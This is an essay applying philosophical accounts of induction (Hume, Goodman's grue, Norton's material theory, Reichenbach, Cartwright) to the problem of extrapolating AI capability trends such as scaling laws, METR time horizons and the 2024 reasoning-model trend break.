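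Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, repeats two examples from the philosopher Wesley Salmon that show why circular justification is a problem. A fortune-teller looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable, and sees that they are. Someone else follows the rule that the next case will be unlike most earlier ones. This rule has usually failed, so according to the rule, it will probably succeed next time. If absurd methods can be used to justify themselves this easily, the same kind of argument doesn't support a sensible method either.

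Bertrand Russell wrote that if Hume's problem had no solution, there was "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Hume, who was calmer about it, thought that habit leads people to expect past regularities to continue, and that this instinct might serve them better than reasoning would.

### Whether knowing the cause helps

The claim that bread will go on feeding people relies on past cases, even when people know how bread feeds them. They know that bread contains starch and that the body breaks starch down into sugar, but they learned what starch does from experience. Hume anticipated the appeal to this kind of knowledge. He imagined Adam, newly created, looking at water for the first time. Adam could not have told from its clearness or fluidity that it could drown him.

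John Stuart Mill tried to justify induction without circularity by appealing to the principle that every event has a cause. He thought people first reach this principle by simple generalisation, and that it then becomes certain enough to support all their other inductions. Norton points out that this is still circular, and that quantum theory later undermined the principle.

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argued instead from explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, luck becomes a poor explanation, and it is reasonable to infer that the coin is biased and will go on favouring heads. Similarly, they held, the best explanation of a long regularity is a law of nature, which will also apply tomorrow. Henderson reports the objection that a law covering only the period observed so far would explain the same evidence. Foster answered that a law limited to a particular period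 would be more mysterious than one without that limit.

Foster may be right about fundamental laws, but many regularities have explanations that give us reason to expect them to end. For example, the best explanation of why a torch has worked every evening for a month is that its battery has been powering it by using up zinc, which is also the best reason to expect the torch to stop working.

Knowing the cause therefore doesn't answer Hume, but it does improve forecasts. Suppose someone moves to Tromsø, in northern Norway, at the end of July, just after the weeks in which the Sun never sets. By late November the newcomer has seen about 120 sunrises in a row. Pierre-Simon Laplace had a formula for such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is

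(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For the newcomer this gives 121/122, or 99%. Then the Sun stays below the horizon until the middle of January.

Laplace's formula suits balls drawn from an urn, where the order of the draws makes no difference. Henderson notes that treating order as irrelevant is a natural way to express Hume's assumption mathematically. It is a poor assumption in Tromsø, because the days get shorter throughout the autumn. An astronomer knows that the Earth's axis is tilted and that Tromsø lies north of the Arctic Circle. The evidence for this comes from the stars, the seasons in other countries and the motions of other planets, and is far more varied than 120 mornings in one town. The astronomer also knows what to watch, because only a change in the Earth's tilt or rotation could change the timetable.

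In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober defended the belief in tomorrow's sunrise in roughly this way. He said that people cite the theory of planetary motion and, if asked why they trust it, cite other observations and other theories. Sober did not think this refuted Hume's scepticism, because he could find no point at which observations alone were enough. But Hume's doubt applies equally to the forecast that a trend will continue and the forecast that it will break, so it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer either. A causal fact such as the tilt of the Earth does give the forecaster a reason to prefer one of them.

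### Which pattern to project

Even someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past still has to decide in what respect. Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with what he called the new riddle of induction, which uses the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

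The same riddle is easy to build from an AI trend. Suppose that all measurements up to December 2026 lie on a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale, or "log-linear". They fit both "log-linear" and "log-linear until January 2027, flat afterwards" perfectly.

The second description looks contrived because it mentions a date. Goodman showed that this depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", our word "green" is the one that mentions a date, because it means "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

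Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so when predictions using the two words conflict, people should go with "green", the better entrenched word. This is a fair description of what people do, but as a justification it comes close to Hume's appeal to habit. It also favours old vocabulary, although Goodman let a new term inherit entrenchment from related older ones. METR's time horizon, introduced only in March 2025, could inherit it from the many other quantities that people have projected along straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but forecasters have also often projected curves that flatten.

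Relying on entrenchment can also lead to the wrong rule. In 1966, the rule "Swedes drive on the left" had been in use for two centuries. But the correct rule was "Swedes drive on the left until 3 September 1967 and on the right afterwards", even though it sounds like one of Goodman's inventions.

*A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) suggests a different test. A pupil has weighed a dumbbell all day and got 3 pounds every time. Someone proposes that it weighs "thrine" pounds, meaning 3 until 11 p.m. and 9 after that. To predict with this rule, the pupil has to check the clock, but so far the check has never changed a prediction. Huegerich therefore credits the past successes to the simpler rule, "predict 3". By the same reasoning, the words "flat afterwards" have contributed nothing to the AI forecast's success.

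This is a good reason not to count past successful predictions as support for the extra clause, but it doesn't show that the clause is false. The Swedish clause about 1967 hadn't contributed to any successful prediction before that September either, yet people had a reason to accept it because parliament had voted for the change.

### The choice of vertical axis

AI forecasters face a version of Goodman's problem even if nobody invents strange words, because what counts as steady progress depends on the vertical axis. The ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon has grown exponentially, by a factor of about 40 for each unit on Ho and colleagues' original capability scale. Three invented models show what this means:

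| Model | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 minute |
| Second | 2 | 40 minutes |
| Third | 3 | 27 hours |

Suppose the fourth model improves on the third by as much as the third improved on the second. If the forecaster measures improvement in units of capability, the fourth model scores 4 and has a horizon of about 1,070 hours, or more than half a year of full-time work. If the forecaster measures it in hours, the gain is another 26 hours and the horizon is 53 hours, or little more than a working week.

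The record counts against the second forecast, because the first gain was 39 minutes and the second was 26 hours. But a straight line on some axis is weak evidence of a steady process, because stretching the axis in the right places can straighten any series that only rises. Ho and colleagues fitted their scale without using any dates, so they didn't straighten the line on purpose. Still, the spacing on their scale comes partly from the S-shaped curve they assumed, and a different curve would space the models differently and might bend the line.

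The choice of axis matters less when forecasting a definite event, such as the date when a model first reaches a horizon of 1,000 hours. Extending the straight capability line gives the same date as extending the matching exponential curve, because both show the same relation on different scales. But whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale.

Early users of thermometers had a similar difficulty. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so a bath that seemed to heat steadily on a mercury thermometer could seem to heat unevenly on an alcohol one. Thermodynamics eventually provided a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory for determining which steps in capability are equal.

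### Local facts in place of a general rule

Goodman and most other philosophers of induction were looking for a general rule that separates good projections from bad ones. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that there isn't one. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

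The inference about bismuth is safe and the one about wax is not, although they have the same form. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

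According to Norton's material theory of induction, a fact about the subject justifies each induction, and no such fact covers every subject. His 2024 book gives the example of Marie Curie, who had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she submitted her doctoral thesis in 1903. She nevertheless stated that its crystals have the same form as those of barium chloride, and other scientists accepted this as true of all radium chloride. They had good reason to, because a century of research had shown that each crystalline substance generally belongs to just one of six systems of crystal shapes. No comparable fact would have allowed Curie to infer that all radium chloride is in Paris, though all her samples were there.

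The theory also accounts for the two predictions that mention dates. Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, and nothing in chemistry suggests that these atoms will absorb light differently after a certain date. In Sweden, the parliamentary vote was the kind of local fact that justifies a prediction with a date in it. A forecaster needs a fact of this kind whether they predict that an AI trend line will bend in January 2027 or that it won't.

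Another of Norton's examples shows a problem for forecasts. He says that if a town's past winters have been snowy, we can soundly infer that its future winters will be too, where the climate isn't changing. But to infer snow in 2040, one needs the climate to stay as it is until 2040, so the fact that justifies the inference is itself partly about the future. Replacing a question about snow with a question about climate is still progress, because a forecaster can measure carbon dioxide in the air and doesn't have to rely on a list of past winters. Norton recommends this in his 2003 paper, where he says that people can control the risk of an induction by investigating the facts behind it.

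John Worrall and Tom Kelly objected that the theory leads to a regress. If every induction needs a fact to license it, and people know that fact through another induction, then that induction needs its own licensing fact, and so on. Kelly imagined the moment just before anyone had made an induction. People would then know only particular things they had observed, and none of these would be general enough to license the first induction.

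Norton answers that investigators can begin by guessing a hypothesis and using it to justify inferences, but they then have a duty to find evidence for it. Sometimes they never find it. Ptolemy, for example, calculated the distances to the planets on the hypothesis that their spheres are packed tightly around the Earth, and astronomers had to discard his distances once they gave up that hypothesis.

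When it goes well, the results support one another. Radiocarbon dating depends on how much carbon-14 the air contained in the past, which researchers worked out from objects of known age, such as the rings of ancient trees. They then used radiocarbon to correct the dates that historians had given to other objects. This reasoning is circular, but unlike the fortune-teller's, it can expose a mistake, because researchers know something is wrong if the two methods disagree.

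The objection assumes that support has to run in one direction, like the floors of a tower, each resting on the one below. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* instead compares support to a toy made of six rods and some cords. No rod touches another, and three don't touch the table. The structure stands because the cords hold each rod in place and the rods keep the cords tight.

Norton concludes that Hume's problem disappears because it arises only for those who want to justify a universal rule of induction. That seems too strong, since one can still ask why the whole network of mutually supporting inferences should hold tomorrow, and he offers no separate guarantee that it will. His account works better as a description of what makes a mature science trustworthy, and it also helps identify fields that have not reached that stage. He describes four rival systems for predicting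 share prices, each built on a different hypothesis about how prices move. None has won general acceptance, despite an enormous record of past trades to test them on. AI forecasting is closer to predicting share prices than to radiocarbon dating.

### Betting on what has worked

Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will work, but in the 1930s he argued that people should use it anyway because they have nothing to lose. His rule was to take the frequency observed so far and expect it to continue. If the frequency of an event settles on a value in the long run, this rule will eventually find that value. If the frequency never settles, there is no stable value for any method to find.

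*The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* notes that the weak word is "eventually". Suppose it rains on 90 of the first 100 days in some place, and from then on it rains on one day in ten. Someone who follows Reichenbach's rule will need another 7,900 days, or nearly 22 years, to get within one percentage point of the right figure. Other rules also reach the right figure eventually. One could add 50/n to the observed frequency after n days. If it has rained on 20 of the first 100 days, this silly rule predicts rain 70% of the time, yet the added amount shrinks towards zero, so the rule converges on the same long-run value as Reichenbach's.

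Gerhard Schurz has revived the argument at the level of methods, which he calls meta-induction. A weather forecaster using this strategy compares the track records of all available prediction methods and relies on those that have done best, rather than projecting the weather itself. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, describes the strategy as provably optimal in a well-defined sense and says it performs well in the short run, where Reichenbach's rule was notoriously weak.

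Machine-learning theorists have proved many results of this type. In one, a forecaster averages the predictions of k methods, giving more weight to those with smaller past errors. If errors range from 0 to 1 and the forecaster sets the weights suitably, the average error over n rounds exceeds that of the best method by at most

√(ln k / 2n)

With ten methods, this limit is about 0.34 after 10 rounds and 0.03 after 1,000. The guarantee limits only how much worse the forecaster does than the best method on the list. If all ten methods extend the same trend and the trend breaks, the forecaster may do no worse than the best of them and still be badly wrong.

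Schurz then takes a second step, arguing that meta-induction recommends ordinary induction because ordinary induction has so far predicted better than crystal balls. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objects that this step depends on a condition that doesn't hold, and *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023) replies that a much weaker condition is enough. Pitts separately objects that people are supposed to learn the track records from history, but it isn't obvious which parts of that history they know.

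Huegerich's version is simpler and easier to apply to trend lines. If reliable methods exist for some kind of prediction, they must have succeeded so far, so people should use the one that has. If none exist, people lose nothing by using it. For this reason, an engineer should design a bridge with Newtonian physics rather than astrology, even without proof that physics will work tomorrow.

This argument works only if a single method has the best record. When two methods have done equally well and now disagree, Huegerich sees no good reason to rely on either until someone has tested them against each other. Forecasters who extend growth curves are often in this position. Suppose the flask of 1,000 bacteria, doubling every hour, has room for only a million, and growth slows as it fills. After four hours, unlimited doubling predicts 16,000 bacteria and the usual equation for limited growth predicts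 about 15,800, a difference too small to detect with a rough count. After 20 hours, the first predicts about a billion and the second just under a million. Measuring the sugar in the flask would help a forecaster choose between them early on, when more counts would hardly help.

### Cartwright on how far an induction should reach

In her interview with Walmsley, Cartwright takes it for granted that people make inductions and asks what justifies the scope of each one, rather than trying to answer Hume. She generalises only to the kinds of case in which a model has already worked, because the exact successes of physics keep occurring in the same few kinds of model. Newtonian mechanics, for example, works very well for rigid rods, compact masses and springs, but she sees no reason to assume that it will do as well with elastic fluids.

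Walmsley objected that the failure to model a situation doesn't show that the laws fail there. Cartwright agreed, but asked why anyone should believe that they hold. Suppose someone uses a magnet to get out a pin stuck between two floorboards. Cartwright thinks this supports the much cruder claim that magnets attract pins, because nobody used an exact law or had a model of the pin and the floorboards. Many people would instead count it as another success for the laws of magnetism. Walmsley also pointed out that physicists can treat far more today than they could in the seventeenth century. Cartwright replied that they had managed this largely by inventing new theories, such as electromagnetism, rather than by discovering that Newton's laws covered everything.

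Her policy is close to Norton's in practice, since both make how far an induction extends depend on evidence about the particular case. It is still an induction, because she expects the kinds of model that have worked to go on working. It also raises Goodman's question again, because somebody has to decide what counts as the same kind. There is good reason to count a training run with ten times the compute and an unchanged recipe as the same kind of case as the runs before it, given how wide a range Kaplan and colleagues' trends covered.

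The next two years of AI progress are harder to classify. There has been only one history of AI, so a forecaster can't point to other histories in which the trend line continued. The forecaster can extend the line from earlier dates and count how often the extension was right. But that record is a good guide to 2028 only if 2028 is relevantly similar to those earlier years. To judge that, the forecaster has to know what was driving the trend at the time.

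## What produces the AI trend lines

Researchers hold the training recipe fixed when they fit a scaling law, but they hold nothing fixed when they plot AI progress against the date. The trend line stays straight only if the combined effect of money, chips, data and methods continues at the same pace.

Even a scaling law can fail when models are built or trained differently. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve, which predicts a model's score on a task from its loss, to 144 training runs of small models. The curve's errors were about four times as large for models with different training text, sizes and network designs as for repeat runs of the original kind, even though the researchers gave it each model's true loss. The average loss often falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks may rise, level off or get worse.

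### From compute to dates

A scaling law becomes a trend against the date if compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose the excess loss over the floor is A × C^(−α), as before, and compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year. After t years

excess loss = A × C₀^(−α) × g^(−αt)

The logarithm of the excess loss falls by the same amount each year, so its plot against the date is a straight line whose slope depends on both α and g. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimates g from Epoch AI data. Training compute grew tenfold every five years (a factor of 1.6 a year) before 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Since then it has grown tenfold every 1.2 years (a factor of 6.8 a year). With α at 0.05, the excess loss would fall by about 2% a year at the slower rate and 9%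 at the faster one, under the same scaling law.

Another ten years at the faster rate would multiply the compute used in a training run by about 200 million, so money or chips will presumably run short before then. Kearns attributes much of the recent investment in AI to faith in the scaling laws. The trend therefore depends partly on investors expecting it to continue. If they lost confidence, compute would grow more slowly even if the scaling law still held.

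Better algorithms also move the line, but their contribution is hard to separate from that of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many inventions help more in larger training runs. In one of his made-up examples, a company's 2026 model uses three times the compute of its 2025 model, and the old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match it. The new methods therefore seem about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tried them with only the 2025 compute, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. Part of the gain credited to algorithms came from having more chips, and would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. Still,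 it is an example of the difficulty Cartwright saw in combining causes outside mechanics.

AI itself has recently become one of the causes. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

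*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes the rest of the speed-up to AI progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Both causes would look the same on a plot that ends today, but forecasts depend on how much each contributed. If AI labour is responsible, better models could speed up progress further, at least until researchers run short of compute for experiments. A new training method might instead produce a burst of gains and then fewer each year.

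All these causes also affect the ECI. Kearns found that when researchers extract underlying abilities from a table of benchmark scores, the dominant one tends to be a proxy for model size. He didn't use the same scores as Epoch AI, so this is only a hint, but much of the ECI's straight line may simply reflect models getting bigger.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

For METR's time horizon, researchers have proposed a more specific mechanism. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need. This would happen if a task were a string of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. If it fails each subtask with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n subtasks is

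(1 − p)^n

An agent that fails each subtask independently with probability p has an even chance of completing a task of n subtasks when n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), or about 0.69/p when p is small. If the agent fails 2% of subtasks, this horizon is about 34 subtasks. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the horizon, so at 1% it is about 69.

This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't necessarily do two days' work by doing one day's work and then the other's. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right.

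The model also explains why the horizon grows at nearly the same rate whatever reliability is required. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. In the subtask model the 80% horizon is about 0.22/p, so when p falls, both horizons lengthen in the same proportion. The model is less accurate about the ratio between them. It makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter as long.

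Subtasks need not be equally hard or independent. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, allows each subtask's chance of success to depend on earlier ones, and works with surprisals, the negative logarithms of these chances. If three subtasks have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their surprisals are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.05. These add up to 0.38, and e^(−0.38) is 0.68, the product of the three chances. Ududec assumes that total surprisal grows roughly as a power of the number of subtasks, and allows for differences between models and between tasks.

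Ududec wanted to explain a flaw in METR's S-shaped fit. Its errors form a pattern, with groups of models together doing better or worse than predicted. That pattern disappeared in his version, but a similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and he doesn't know why. Perhaps some tasks call for the same skill, which their length doesn't capture.

The failure rate p could reflect random slips, like a typist's, or subtasks the agent can't do. Random slips would make repeated attempts at a task come out differently. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of p therefore seems to come from subtasks an agent can't do, and running it again won't help with those.

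### Whether the risk stays constant

Human testers succeed at long tasks more often than they would if their risk of failure were constant over time. Ord noted that they had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be below 1%, but it was above 20%. People may be better than AI models at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The testers also differed in ability, which could produce the same effect.

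In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant risk for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the curve

probability of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, against 0.37 for humans. As models improved, λ grew and k hardly changed.

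Zhao shows that we can't tell from these numbers what happens during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure at each step, and the other half are hard, with a 50% risk. The average risk at the first step is 30%. More of the hard tasks fail there, so the attempts still going are mostly easy ones. The average risk therefore falls to 24% at the second step and 19% at the third, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's, if it is shallow enough, is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mix in a footnote to his original essay.

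Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task, which provide more information. He found no evidence of falling risk, and some evidence of rising risk in the strongest models. But this interpretation depends on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than they would be in a short one.

He tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps, eight times each as a complete task and eight times each as the first half of a 48-step task. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 of the long one. A second open model showed a larger drop. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. These exercises differ greatly from METR's software tasks, but they show that p can depend on the length of the whole task, contrary to the simple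 subtask model.

### Why the failure rate might fall steadily

The subtask model explains why success drops as tasks get longer, but not why the horizon grows over time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the probability of failing each subtask, p, must halve every seven months, and the model doesn't explain why it would.

Practice is a plausible reason. Agents mostly fail at unfamiliar subtasks, and more training on relevant material leaves fewer of these. If p falls as a power of the amount of training, and that amount grows exponentially, then p falls exponentially with time. Transistor prices may have fallen for a similar reason. In many industries, unit costs drop by a roughly fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Chip production grew exponentially for decades, so under this rule the price of a transistor would fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year.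 Nobody has established a comparable rule for AI agents.

Effective training input means compute and data, adjusted for how well the training methods use them. If the horizon were proportional to this input, and the input grew by a factor of g each year, the horizon would double every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

| Yearly growth in training input | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon in two years |
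|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 100 times |
| 4 times | 6 months | 16 times |
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 2.25 times |

A company might sustain tenfold growth for a while by moving chips it already owns to a new kind of training. Fourfold growth might require steadily rising budgets, and growth might fall to 1.5-fold if budgets stay flat and only the chips improve. The relation between training and horizon is the same in every row, but the plot of horizon against date would bend sharply if a company went from the first row to the third.

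The doubling times depend heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If the original seven-month doubling came entirely from compute growing at the rate Kearns gives, the horizon grew only as compute to the power of 0.6. With that exponent, inputs growing by a factor of 1.5 a year would double the horizon every 33 months instead of every 20.5.

### Two curves through the same points

Like the two growth curves for the bacteria in the flask, forecasts of AI performance can agree at first and diverge later. Here are two invented rules for how a test score depends on training compute, C. Under the first, each doubling of compute adds 16.7 points. Under the second, the score is 100 / (1 + 100/C), which is an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale and never exceeds 100.

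| Compute (C) | Constant gain per doubling | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 400 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| 800 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| 1,600 | 116.7 | 94.1 |

Up to 200 units of compute, no realistic test could distinguish the rules. By 1,600 units, the first rule gives an impossible score if the test is out of 100.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found the same thing in real training. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted both kinds of curve to the scores up to step 200, where the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Then they continued to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the constant-gain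 rule. The other model's average score levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted, and the constant-gain rule increasingly overestimated it.

Adding about a tenth more problems of another kind therefore seems to have changed which forecast was right, although some of the difference may be luck because there was only one long run of each sort. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of reinforcement learning, that both curves closely approximate the same process over a short enough range. Their explanation is that training makes the model choose successful strategies more often, so there is little left to gain this way once it nearly always chooses a good one. This gives a reason to expect performance to level off eventually, which we can't get from either curve's fit to the first 200 steps.

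The same problem affects claims about very reliable agents. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead. But the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is only a twentieth as long as on METR's, and an employer who needs 99% reliability can't tell from the data which estimate to believe.

### The test as part of what produces the line

A trend's generating conditions are everything that must stay in place for the trend to continue as before. For METR's line, they include the test itself, which consists of a set of tasks, the times people took to do them and a method of fitting curves.

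The choice of tasks affects the recent slope. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. But it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The new tasks therefore made recent progress seem a fifth to a quarter faster.

Few tasks in the new set were too hard for the latest models, so the results depended increasingly on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, so the mistake had changed the trend line's slope as well as its level.

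Nathan Witkin thinks the whole measure is beyond repair. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes several criticisms of the original version:

- The tasks were tidier than real work. On the messier half of those lasting a minute or more, no model then available succeeded more than 30% of the time.
- Many tasks, and some of their solutions, were already public, so models may have seen them in training.
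- The human times for the main set of software tasks came from about three successful attempts per task, by people recruited mainly through METR's professional network.
- METR paid these people by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed.

The usual defence is that such faults distort all the times alike and so leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the distortion probably isn't uniform, because a specialist would save more time on a long task than on a short one.

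A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a task recorded as taking one minute is timed accurately, but one recorded as taking eight hours would take a specialist only two, with the error growing steadily in between. The 8.9 doublings from one minute to eight hours would then really be the 6.9 doublings from one minute to two hours. A seven-month doubling time would become nine months, so growth would be slower but still exponential. If the error instead begins only at one-hour tasks, the three doublings from one hour to eight would shrink to one, and recent progress would be a third as fast as it looks.

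Witkin also objects that METR's published margins of error ignore uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the results with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the margins of error on the horizons widened by 14%. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

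This is a good answer to the complaint about small samples, but it doesn't rule out an error that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one that could change the doubling time but can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and true progress is faster than the plot shows, which is the opposite of what Witkin suspects.

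The complaint about tidy tasks is harder to answer. A reader replied to Witkin that a follow-up study by METR had probably refuted those who expected no exponential trend outside software. But the length of task that an agent can manage may still be very different in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from METR's data using ECI scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for some of the gap. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the slope of the trend may also depend on the kind of work.

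One likely cause of METR's trend line is that companies train models on the same sort of task that METR uses to test them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and METR scored all its original tasks automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The match between training and testing may explain much of the original line's steepness, so a forecaster can't assume that the same slope applies to work that is hard to score.

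## How AI trends behaved when their conditions changed, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Measured AI progress then sped up. Forecasters call this kind of clear change in a fitted trend's slope a trend break, and several more possible breaks have appeared since.

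### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

By Epoch AI's estimate, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 127 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A forecaster who assumed 6 points a year from there would have expected about 133 by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, but o3 scored 149. The two models have roughly the same pretraining loss, so a forecaster who tracked only the loss would also have missed the change.

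METR's time horizons also began to grow faster. The original 2025 study mentioned that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but only six models supported this. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later revision, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. METR's own estimate in January 2026, for models released since 2024, was 89 days. Horizons grow about tenfold a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

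In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by comparing eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

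The analysts used four measures of capability. On three of them (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This result held when the analysts changed which models they included and how they counted the gaps between releases.

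However, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure. Six months is too short to distinguish a new straight line from the start of an accelerating curve, though the two would be far apart after a few years. None of the eight curves was S-shaped, so the test didn't compare acceleration with growth that levels off.

Drawing the two lines also required knowing which models were reasoning models, which can't be determined from the dates alone. Nobody could have drawn the second line before September 2024. Knowing about the new training method therefore helped forecasters after it arrived, but the test doesn't show that they could have predicted its arrival.

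The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. If so, progress accelerated only where companies had applied this training, which is good evidence that the training was the cause. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

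### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

Two months before Epoch AI's test, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in June 2025. METR had also considered such curves, but placed the inflection point far in the future.

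Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, the base capability of the underlying language model and the reasoning capability that further training adds. Each improves at its own rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the base part gains 4, 2, 1 and 0 points in four successive years, while the reasoning part starts later and gains 0, 3, 6 and 3. The total gains are 4, 5, 7 and 3. Progress seems to accelerate for three years, even though the base part is slowing, and then slows sharply in the fourth.

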